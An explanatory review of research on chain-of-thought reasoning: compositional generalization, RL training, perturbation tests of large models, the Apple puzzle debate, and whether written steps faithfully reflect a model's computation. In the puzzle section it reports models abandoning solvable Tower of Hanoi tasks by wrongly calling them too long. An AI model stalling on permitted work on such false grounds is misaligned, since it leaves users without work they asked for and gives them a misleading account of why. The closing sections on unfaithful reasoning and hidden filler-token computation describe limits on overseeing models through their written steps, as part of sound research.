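Finding the mayor of the capital of France takes two hops, from France to Paris and from Paris to its mayor. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, trained small GPT-2-style models on invented facts that could be chained this way, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-hop questions used only 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared in two-hop questions only in the test.

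Models trained only on final answers needed very long training to solve new two-hop questions about the 95%, and they never learned to combine the remaining facts, even after millions of updates. Models that also learned to write the linking entity (Paris, in the example) were almost perfect on the 95% within about 4,000 updates. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that these models also combined the remaining facts with nearly 100% accuracy. So only the models that wrote steps had learned a rule for combining facts.

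Part of the explanation comes from *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), which studied models that don't write steps. These models could use a fact for the second hop only if they had already done so in training. Knowing the fact or having used it for the first hop wasn't enough. This is probably because a model answering in one pass looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so it has to learn the same fact in both places. Once a model writes "Paris", the word is fed back into its lower layers, and the model can look up the mayor as it would for any question about Paris. Yao and colleagues examined their models internally and found that, after writing the linking entity, the models worked out the answer from that entity and the second relation in the question, ignoring the original entity and the first relation.

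However, writing the steps didn't always help. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) left different parts of two-hop questions out of the training data. Models with a chain of thought always succeeded when the omitted part was a pairing of the linking entity with the attribute in question, but never when it was the first entity. With other omissions, some training runs succeeded and others failed, without a clear pattern. To succeed, the models had to write names in positions where they had never seen them, and the paper speculates that several rules of thumb were competing. If so, the same data can produce a general rule in one run and a narrow one in another.

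### Enough variety to rule out shortcuts

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, measured how many combinations a model has to see. They used sparse parity, the puzzle of whether secret positions in a string hold an odd number of 1s, and counted each choice of positions as a separate task. The prompt gives solved examples of one task, and the model must work out the positions from them and then answer for a new string. In its steps, the model writes the running result after each secret position.

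With 15 bits and seven secret positions, there are 6,435 possible tasks. Models trained on 122 of them got more than 95% accuracy on tasks they hadn't seen. In a smaller version, models that didn't write steps barely beat chance on unseen tasks, no matter how many tasks they trained on.

A theorem explains why so few training tasks are enough. Suppose each task has T steps with D options at each, which gives Dᵀ possible tasks. An idealised learner with unlimited examples of each training task needs only about D × ln(100DT) randomly chosen tasks, because each option only has to appear once at each step. After N random tasks, the chance that a given option has never appeared at a given step is about e^(−N/D). When N = D × ln(100DT), that chance is 1/(100DT). There are DT combinations of step and option, so the chance that any of them is missing is at most about 1%.

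Whether learned steps carry over also depends on which tasks are missing from training. With ten bits and three secret positions, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed every training task that used both position 4 and position 6. Accuracy on those tasks was still 96.2%. They then removed every task in which position 5 came second, and accuracy on those was 45.6%, about the same as guessing. Position 5 could still come first or third in training, but the model had not learned that it could also come second.

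In DataAlchemy, by contrast, the model failed when just one pair of operations was left out of training, probably because it could fit the remaining data while ignoring some of its instructions. In the parity tasks, several other positions could still follow position 4, so the model had to use the prompt to determine which came next.

Abedsoltan and colleagues found a similar benefit when models translated a word through a chain of languages. Training on a few hundred chains was enough for models to handle about a million. But the number of training chains needed grew in proportion to chain length, which is faster than the theorem predicts. They suspect this is because errors accumulate, so each step in a longer chain must be more precise to reach the same final accuracy.

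Developers can also train separate skills in a way that makes them easier to combine. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) did this by changing the format of single-skill training examples. Without any training on combinations, models trained on the ordinary format already reached 82.3% exact match on string puzzles that needed three skills. The new format raised this to 86.7%.

### When only the answer earns a reward

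All these models learned by copying correct steps, whereas reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct final answers. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies when such rewards lead to a general procedure. In its puzzle, the model receives a scrambled list of links between points, which form two separate chains, and must name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. The model earns the same reward whether it follows the links one at a time or wanders back and forth until it happens to reach the end.

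They proved two results for a simplified one-layer transformer that starts with a slight preference for moving forward. If a fixed share of the training puzzles start within a few links of the end, the model learns to move forward almost every time, and the learned procedure works from any starting point. The training required grows roughly with the square of the chain length. If every puzzle starts far from the end, the model hardly changes for a training time that grows exponentially with chain length. Over a long chain, an untrained model is almost certain to jump to the wrong place at some point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward carries almost no information about whether its steps were good.

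Experiments that dropped most of the simplifying assumptions supported this. Ran-Milo and colleagues used chains of 12 points and trained a model only on puzzles that needed at most four steps, then tested it on puzzles that needed up to eleven. It solved all of them by following one link at a time. Each puzzle arranged the points at random, so a link between any two points could have appeared in training. The individual steps were therefore familiar, but the model had to repeat them more times than it had before.

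They then applied reinforcement learning (RL) to two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The task was to find the value of one variable in a shuffled list of equations, where every variable is 0 or 1. The hardest problems required 14 calculations that each depended on an earlier one. The table shows accuracy on those problems, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
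|---|---|---|
| Only the hardest | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| All levels of difficulty | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Up to 9 dependent calculations | 91.6% | 98.6% |

The models learned almost nothing from training on exactly the problems in the test, but did very well after training on easier ones. The greater variety of the easier sets doesn't fully explain this. With three levels of difficulty in each set, Qwen scored 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15. Training only on very simple problems also failed, so the models needed both simple problems and some harder ones.

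The prompt didn't include a method for solving the equations, so unlike the models in Atom-Task, these models had to work out what to calculate first. On a version with a single chain of dependencies, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back from the target variable and then calculating forwards. Qwen's original training data may well have included this strategy, but Qwen had to apply it to new equations, over more steps than its RL training required.

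### Steps that keep track of the problem

The content of the written steps also affects how far a skill carries over. When Liang and colleagues removed the input strings and the list of remaining operations from the Atom-Task chains, average accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step puzzles and from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step puzzles. The original question still listed all the operations, but the model now had to work out its place in the list.

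*In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in FrozenLake, a visual-planning task in which a player has to cross a grid to reach a treasure without falling into a lake. Neuhaus and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts both images and text, on 1,000 small maps (3×3 to 6×6) and varied what it wrote before the answer. They then tested it on maps up to 10×10, with the treasure further away than in any training map. The table shows the results for models that received each map as a list of coordinates.

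| What the model wrote before its answer | Familiar sizes | Larger maps, greater distances |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 7% |
| A description of each choice | 91% | 9% |
| The coordinates after each move | 93% | 75% |
| Descriptions and coordinates | 95% | 83% |
| The steps of A*, a standard search method | 98% | 74% |

The descriptions sound most like a person thinking aloud, since they cover which way the treasure lies and whether a lake blocks the path. But they don't record where the player is, and the model trained on them alone did hardly better on larger maps than the one trained without steps. All five models did well on familiar map sizes, so an ordinary test on those sizes would have missed most of the difference. More varied training data also helped. When it included every shortest path for each of the same 1,000 maps, the model that wrote descriptions and coordinates improved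 from 83% to 91% on the larger maps.

These models still often failed on maps with an unfamiliar structure. Most training maps had a shortest path that used only one or two directions, such as up and right. On maps of familiar size where every shortest path needed all four directions, the A* model's accuracy fell from 98% to 52%. On larger maps it was 17%.

An accumulation of small errors probably doesn't explain the drop on familiar sizes. A* examines each square at most once, so a 6×6 map takes at most 36 search steps. Even if the ordinary maps took only five steps on average, 98% accuracy on them would mean the model got each step right about 99.6% of the time, and a 36-step search would then succeed about 86% of the time. The model had apparently learned to carry out the search in the situations its training maps produced, but not in every situation the method covers.

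Training the A* model on another 1,000 maps, all requiring moves in four directions, raised its accuracy on such maps from 52% to 96% at sizes used in training and from 17% to 55% at larger sizes. The model also improved on maps with many turns, which the new training hadn't targeted, and on average did at least as well as before on the original tests. When Neuhaus and colleagues gave similar training to the model that wrote descriptions and coordinates, it improved on the difficult maps but got worse on most of the original tests.

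## Do large models fail when familiar problems are changed?

Large models do fail on changed versions of familiar problems, but the newest ones handle many changes that models from 2023 to 2025 could not. Their remaining failures seem to come more from images and unfamiliar features than from the length of a problem. The evidence is less clear than for small models because outsiders can't check what a large model trained on. So researchers take a kind of problem that must be common in the training data and change one thing about it. If accuracy falls even though the same method still works, the model was probably relying partly on the familiar version.

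### New numbers, number bases and ciphers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple changed only the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K word problems, generating 50 versions of each. Models generally did worse on the new versions than on the originals. The average loss ranged from a fraction of a percentage point for GPT-4o to about nine points for a small Mistral model, so the strongest model's accuracy barely depended on the original numbers.

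Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The kiwis' size doesn't matter, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by 17.5 points and that of the worst-affected model by about 65. Putting similar examples in the prompt didn't solve the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

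A model that subtracts the small kiwis is certainly following a pattern from school problems, where nearly every number matters. But a pupil might make the same mistake for the same reason, and it would help to know how often people do. The drop is good evidence that these models treated the changed problems as the usual kind. It doesn't show that they couldn't do the arithmetic or work out which quantities to add.

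Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed a rule instead of the wording in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One of their 11 tasks was adding two-digit numbers in unusual bases. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine, so 57 + 26 is 84: 7 + 6 makes one nine with 4 left over, and 5 + 2 + 1 is 8. GPT-4 was almost always right in base 10 and much less accurate in other bases, even when it wrote out its steps. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. The model had learned something that it could apply outside base 10, since a memorised table of base-10 sums would be useless in base 9. However, its accuracy depended on how common the base was.

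Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) separated several such influences in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. They asked models to decode shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on. With a shift of three, CAT becomes FDW. Three things affected accuracy:

- **Memorization.** Models did unusually well with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet under the name rot13.
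- **The probability of the answer.** GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% when the correct answer was an unlikely string of letters to 70% when it was a likely one.
- **The number of steps.** Accuracy fell as the shift grew, then rose again for the largest shifts. Going back 25 places is the same as going forward one, so the model was apparently taking the shorter way round.

The third effect is hard to explain if the model only retrieves answers, because retrieval should not get worse with each extra place a letter is shifted in the alphabet. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 used both memorization and a noisy form of real step-by-step reasoning. It is therefore a mistake to ask which of the two a model "really" does on this task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1, a reasoning model, did far better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, but was still more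 accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text.

The best models of late 2026 are much more reliable at following rules in text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that are easy for people, including some that require manipulating symbols by a stated rule regardless of their usual meaning. In the mathematical and algorithmic part, each question came in four versions, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a 98.3% chance of answering every version correctly on all four attempts. These tasks differ from Wu's and Prabhakar's, but they are a demanding test of the same kind of ability. That ability also depends on the model's intermediate reasoning. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on this part fell from 97.5% to 55.1%.

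### Longer problems

A model can fail when a problem gets longer, even if the rules stay the same. In an early example, PaLM did worse on Wei and colleagues' letter-joining test when the names were longer than those in its prompt.

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus worked examples of stacking blocks, with explanations that ranged from a general method for any planning problem to a recipe for one narrow type. Only the narrow recipes helped much, and even those soon stopped working as the stacks grew taller than the ones in the examples. The results were similar on scaled-up versions of tasks from the early CoT papers, including letter joining.

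The procedure for stacking four blocks also works for ten, so these models hadn't learned the general procedure from the prompt, or couldn't carry it out reliably. Newer reasoning models no longer need the procedure in the prompt. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro can write valid plans for problems with hundreds of blocks, even after random strings replace all the names.

Some researchers think models still have a limit that more training won't remove. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models puzzles that required finding a series of operations to turn one arrangement into another. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% when the shortest solution had 10 operations to 34% at 30, and to below 10% beyond 50. The twelve models in the study fell below 50% accuracy at between 19 and 31 operations. Models that could call a program to do the exact calculations scored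 76% to 94%, compared with 17% to 42% for those that relied on written steps alone.

Guo and colleagues argue that each step becomes more error-prone as the text grows because the model's attention spreads over more of it. Training a model on solutions of the best length raised its score by less than three points, which they take as evidence that the architecture causes the problem. But by their own estimate, the spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors, and they didn't measure the rest. The task also mixes two difficulties, finding the operations and keeping track of their effects, and the number of possible sequences of operations grows very quickly with length.

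Models can complete longer sequences of steps when they already know what to do next. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used MD5, a standard procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint and gives a completely different result if a single bit is wrong. An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, followed the procedure through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. In most of the runs it completed, every value was exact. Tools performed the individual operations, so this doesn't test unaided calculation, but the model still had to keep track of the current step and pass on the right numbers.

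### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) is the best-known and most disputed study of how models perform as problems get larger. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used puzzles because they distrusted mathematics exams. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better, which suggests that some of the 2024 questions were in the training data. A puzzle can also be made larger without changing its rules, and a simulator can check every move.

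Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps two sets of checkers on a line. In River Crossing, the solver moves actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Blocks World is a familiar block-stacking task. The researchers compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that don't write long chains of thought (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3). They also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

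On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero, which Shojaee and colleagues call a collapse. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

The models failed at about the same puzzle size even when they were given the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Success also depended more on the puzzle than on the number of moves. Claude solved nearly all five-disk towers, which take 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had rarely seen larger river crossings in training because the web contains few examples.

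Sceptics saw the study as confirming their doubts. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, said it showed that even reasoning models can't reliably reason beyond their training distribution. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that Apple had found the models' inference horizon, the limit on how many steps they can follow.

The puzzles don't fit that reading very well. The Tower of Hanoi is one of the most familiar programming exercises, so a model that fails on it at eight disks was almost certainly trained on many examples of the procedure. The river crossing with three pairs is also a classic, usually told about jealous husbands and their wives. Only the characters are new, so a shortage of examples doesn't easily explain why Claude failed at that size.

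### Were the answers simply too long?

A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, because all the smaller disks have to move out of the way of the largest and then back on top of it. Each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, estimates that writing out each move takes about 10 tokens.

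| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

At 13 disks and above, the answer can't fit within 64,000 tokens. But Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, where the answer easily fits, and suggests that they chose to stop. In a separate replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk tower, and nearly all the programs worked, though there were only a few trials.

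The other main objection, that some of the puzzles were impossible, is correct. The river crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues marked models wrong for not solving it. Lawsen adds that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a merely valid one, although the simulator accepted either.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion because the models had already failed on smaller puzzles. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the limit on output length could matter. They also objected that writing a program for a famous puzzle doesn't test reasoning, since the program is probably in the training data.

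That is a fair answer to the program test, which shows at most that the models know the procedure. The early mistakes are evidence against a simple limit on length. They also can't come only from a constant error rate per move. If Claude got 95% of the 31-move towers right, that rate would give it only about a 6% chance of a mistake in the first 40 moves of a taller one. Something about the taller tower made even the early moves worse.

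The revised version also contains a result that weakens the idea of a fixed threshold. R1 failed at Blocks World from 4 blocks when it always chose the most probable token (a temperature of zero), but with ordinary sampling, which leaves some of the choice to chance, it didn't collapse until 30. Because the threshold moved this far when only the method of choosing tokens changed, it is weak evidence of a limit on reasoning.

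Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few moves at a time, continuing each time from where the last answer ended. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of it took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

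The river-crossing results were very different once the team used only solvable puzzles. Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four, which takes almost 200 crossings. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. This is probably because a boat for four allows a simple routine, in which two pairs cross and one comes back, and no actor is ever separated from their agent. The smaller boat leaves few safe sequences, and the model has to search for one. The number of moves therefore doesn't determine how hard a puzzle is. But a simple routine doesn't guarantee success either, since Gemini failed on the towers, which also have one.

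*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models stop because the answer looks too long. The researchers gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, whose full solutions all fit within the models' length limits. A panel of language models then sorted the failures into responses that described the task as too much for the model and attempts that contained mistakes.

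| Model | Failures from stopping early | Failures from mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

The two reasoning models at the centre of Apple's study stopped early most often. Lawsen's explanation is largely right for them, and stopping early also explains why they wrote less as the puzzles grew. The models that cited the solution's length overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned a model on successful solutions that didn't contain this behaviour, which more than halved it and raised accuracy. But stopping early doesn't prove that a model could have finished, and the other four models mostly failed by making mistakes.

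Shojaee and colleagues therefore found a real failure but described it too broadly. The models they tested couldn't reliably write out the steps of a long, simple procedure, partly because they stopped attempting it. This failure matters to anyone who relies on such a model. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose group published similar results, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably whether or not we call it reasoning.

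### Have newer models solved the problem?

In 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a quirk of training and that models "starting with GPT-5.5" don't have the problem. Bubeck gave no test results and said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. The nearest published tests use either slightly older models or different puzzles, so they are only indirect evidence about Bubeck's claim.

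The models just before GPT-5.5 still failed when puzzles became hard enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty, including three of the four Apple had used. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded on the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro failed there but did best on logic formulas and Checker Jumping. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro also stayed reliable on river crossings, where the models Apple tested had failed almost at once. Every model failed the hardest water-jug puzzles, which require measuring an exact amount of water with two jugs.

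Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that followed an algorithm would get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse shows that it relies on rules of thumb. But occasional slips would produce a similar collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of a perfect solution falls from 88% at seven disks to less than 2% at twelve.

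GPT-5 sometimes wrote less when puzzles became too hard, as Apple's models had. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles at each level. Three of the kinds show how much its behaviour varied. The numbers in brackets are the average number of tokens it wrote.

| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
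|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 5 of 5 (2,319) | 5 of 5 (5,098) | 5 of 5 (13,840) | 0 of 5 (40,030) |
| Mosaic | 5 of 5 (1,206) | 5 of 5 (3,708) | 4 of 5 (21,926) | 0 of 5 (8,904) |
| Galaxies | 5 of 5 (8,991) | 2 of 5 (21,186) | 0 of 5 (17,833) | 0 of 5 (5,402) |

On Keen, GPT-5 wrote more at every level and still failed the hardest puzzles. On the other two, it wrote much less at the hardest levels, so stopping early may again explain part of the failure.

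*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on pictures of mazes. The model solved 96% with medium reasoning effort and 92% with low, but 15% with none. GPT-5.4 solved 91% at medium effort, so the improvement between the two models was gradual. The results also show how much both models depend on their written steps. The Claude models of the same period solved only 2% to 6%, with or without reasoning, so a result for one company's models may not apply to another's.

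*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested models on mazes that they had to explore one action at a time. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 50 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, while no earlier model solved more than 4. The new models sometimes completed mazes that took 77 to 89 actions, where the earlier ones had failed all 60 attempts. Path length explained 11% to 21% of the variation in how far the earlier models got, but about 2% for Astra and less than 1% for Opus 5.5.

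This is roughly what we would expect from Bubeck's statement, because length was no longer the main obstacle. But both models still failed most of the mazes, because they treated an unfamiliar object as though it followed a familiar convention. At the same path length, adding a switch and a gate reduced Astra's progress score by 0.57 and Opus 5.5's by 0.38, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for the earlier models. The larger drop doesn't necessarily mean the new models are more rigid, since a model that gets further in ordinary mazes has more progress to lose. Even so, these results support the sceptics' original concern, that models apply what they know where it doesn't belong, more than they support the claim about complexity.

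### Shortcuts and small changes

A model can also get the right answer by using an unintended rule that happens to work. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested for this with coloured-grid puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. The researchers asked models to state the rule as well as give the answer. According to Quanta Magazine, reasoning models did extremely well on such puzzles but often relied on "surface-level 'shortcuts'". For example, if the intended rule is to keep the largest shape, and the largest shape in every example is also red, a model could keep whatever is red instead. Its answers would be correct until it met a puzzle whose largest shape was blue.

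As with Zhao and colleagues' letter puzzles, the examples fit both rules, so using the shortcut isn't always a failure of reasoning. But people more often choose the intended rule, and a system that chooses differently will surprise its users when the two rules give different answers.

Well-known riddles can test for a similar habit, because a small change can give a riddle a different answer. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concluded that they respond to how a problem looks instead of what it requires. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, so the result is weak evidence of how they answer after writing out a long chain of reasoning.

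Kelly and colleagues' exam does cover reasoning modes, and it directly measures the effect of small changes. Each of its 136 questions has four versions that need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. The researchers gave 18 models six attempts at each of the 544 prompts. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their average chance of getting four attempts at all four versions right was 86%.

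Much of that gap arises because even a small error rate compounds over repeated attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, so if its errors were random, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, which means its errors were clustered. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

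The failures don't suggest that the models lack the skills. A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely to fail the others, and when one of the top twelve models got a question wrong, it usually failed only one version. But different models tended to fail the same version. On one spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused hardly any trouble. Small changes can therefore matter a lot, even when people checking the questions see no difference in the logic.

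The exam exaggerates how often this happens. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model from an earlier group had failed, so the scores don't apply to everyday questions. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on average, even after the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three in four people solved. The researchers didn't ask any person the same question 16 times. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, but were good at counting objects in pictures, which the models often got wrong.

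Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so most of these failures are poor evidence about reasoning in text. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, much as sceptics would expect. Another 132 failures were on simple procedures in text, and the smallest models produced 111 of them. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

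## Do the written steps produce the answer?

Written steps often help produce the answer, especially when the model couldn't have solved the problem without them. But models also write steps that have little effect on the answer, and they can use text in ways no reader would guess from its meaning. Even a chain of thought that helps produce the answer may leave out something else that influenced it.

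### Valid, causal and faithful steps

People who ask whether a chain of thought is "real" may have any of three properties in mind.

| Property | What it means | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Each step follows from the question and the earlier steps | Check the steps by hand, with a program or with another model |
| Causal role | The answer depends on the steps | Change or remove steps and see whether the answer changes |
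| Faithfulness | The text reflects the computation that produced the answer | Look for influences the text omits, or examine the model's internal states |

Suppose a model has to add 347 and 285. If it computes 632 in its layers and then writes out the carrying, the steps are valid but did not help produce the answer. If it writes 7 + 5 = 13 and then answers 633, the steps are invalid but did help produce the answer. If it computes the sum's rough size and last digit separately, then writes out the carrying method taught in school, the steps are valid but unfaithful, because they don't describe the method it used.

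Tests of whether a written step affects the answer are easy to misread. If altering a step doesn't change the answer, the step may have been useless, or the model may have used the same information from elsewhere or corrected the altered step.

### Cutting chains short and planting mistakes

Many later studies use tests from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. Its chains were short, averaging four sentences. In one test, the researchers cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for an immediate answer. In another, they planted a mistake in one sentence and let the model write the rest.

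In one question, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the planted mistake changed 24% to 20% in the written steps, the model calculated 6%. This wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%. The model used the altered figure even though the question still contained the correct one.

The table shows four of the eight sets. The last two columns give roughly the average share of answers that changed.

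| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The steps mattered most on the algebra problems, which the model did badly on without them. It could answer nearly all the easy science questions correctly without the steps, so they made little difference there. On the logic questions, the steps changed many answers without improving accuracy.

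Larger models often depended less on their steps. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing steps more often than the 175-billion one did. Lanham and colleagues describe this as less faithful reasoning in larger models, but it could equally mean that a more capable model can work out more of the answer before it starts writing. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* retests the result on other models and, as its title suggests, questions whether the measure can be separated from accuracy. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without steps, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when the belief was weak. An unchanged answer is therefore an unreliable sign of unfaithfulness.

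### Dots instead of words

Extra tokens give a model more computation even if they mean nothing. Lanham and colleagues tested whether this explains the gains from chain of thought by replacing the chain with a row of dots, and accuracy didn't improve on any set of questions. They also had another model reword the chains, which made almost no difference to accuracy. So the tested model's gains came neither from the extra tokens alone nor from information hidden in the exact wording.

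However, a model can learn to use dots. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers to solve algorithmic problems with dots in place of steps. This worked only when the training data also included worked steps that the model could carry out in parallel. When the data instead included steps that depended on earlier results, the dots gave no benefit on the longer problems, as the theory of serial computation predicts.

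Some large models now benefit from filler without any special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes Ryan Greenblatt's tests on questions that require linking several facts. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-link questions rose from 18% to 34% with 300 tokens of counting before the answer. The paper also reports gains on systems of equations in its own experiments. Longer filler helped more up to a point, then the benefit levelled off and later shrank.

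Filler affects the model's answer but has no relevant content, so the useful computation must happen inside the model, where readers of the text can't see it. This doesn't show that ordinary written steps work the same way. Even with filler, Gemini got two-thirds of the three-link questions wrong, and a written step could have recorded each linking fact.

### Steps from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further and trained models on steps from a different problem. The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each normal training example contained the maze, a record of how the A* search method explored it, and the path. For the "swapped" examples, the researchers shuffled the search records among the mazes but kept each maze with its own correct path.

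The models were transformers with about 380 million parameters, trained from scratch on 500,000 examples. The table shows how often they found a legal path in new mazes of the type they had trained on.

| Search records in training | Mazes of branching corridors | Mazes with randomly placed walls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| Correct | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| From another maze | 83.3% | 89.1% |

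The models trained on swapped records also did better on some unfamiliar mazes. Among models trained on mazes with random walls, for example, those given swapped records scored 95.4% on cave-like mazes, and those given correct records scored 62.1%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the records help for some reason other than what they mean to a reader.

That conclusion is hard to avoid for the swapped models. They were far more accurate than models without search records, even though their records described a different maze. The extra tokens may have allowed hidden computation, as the dots did. But this doesn't show that the models trained on correct records made no use of them, because changing the training data produced different models. Testing what the normal models relied on would require editing their records as they solved a maze.

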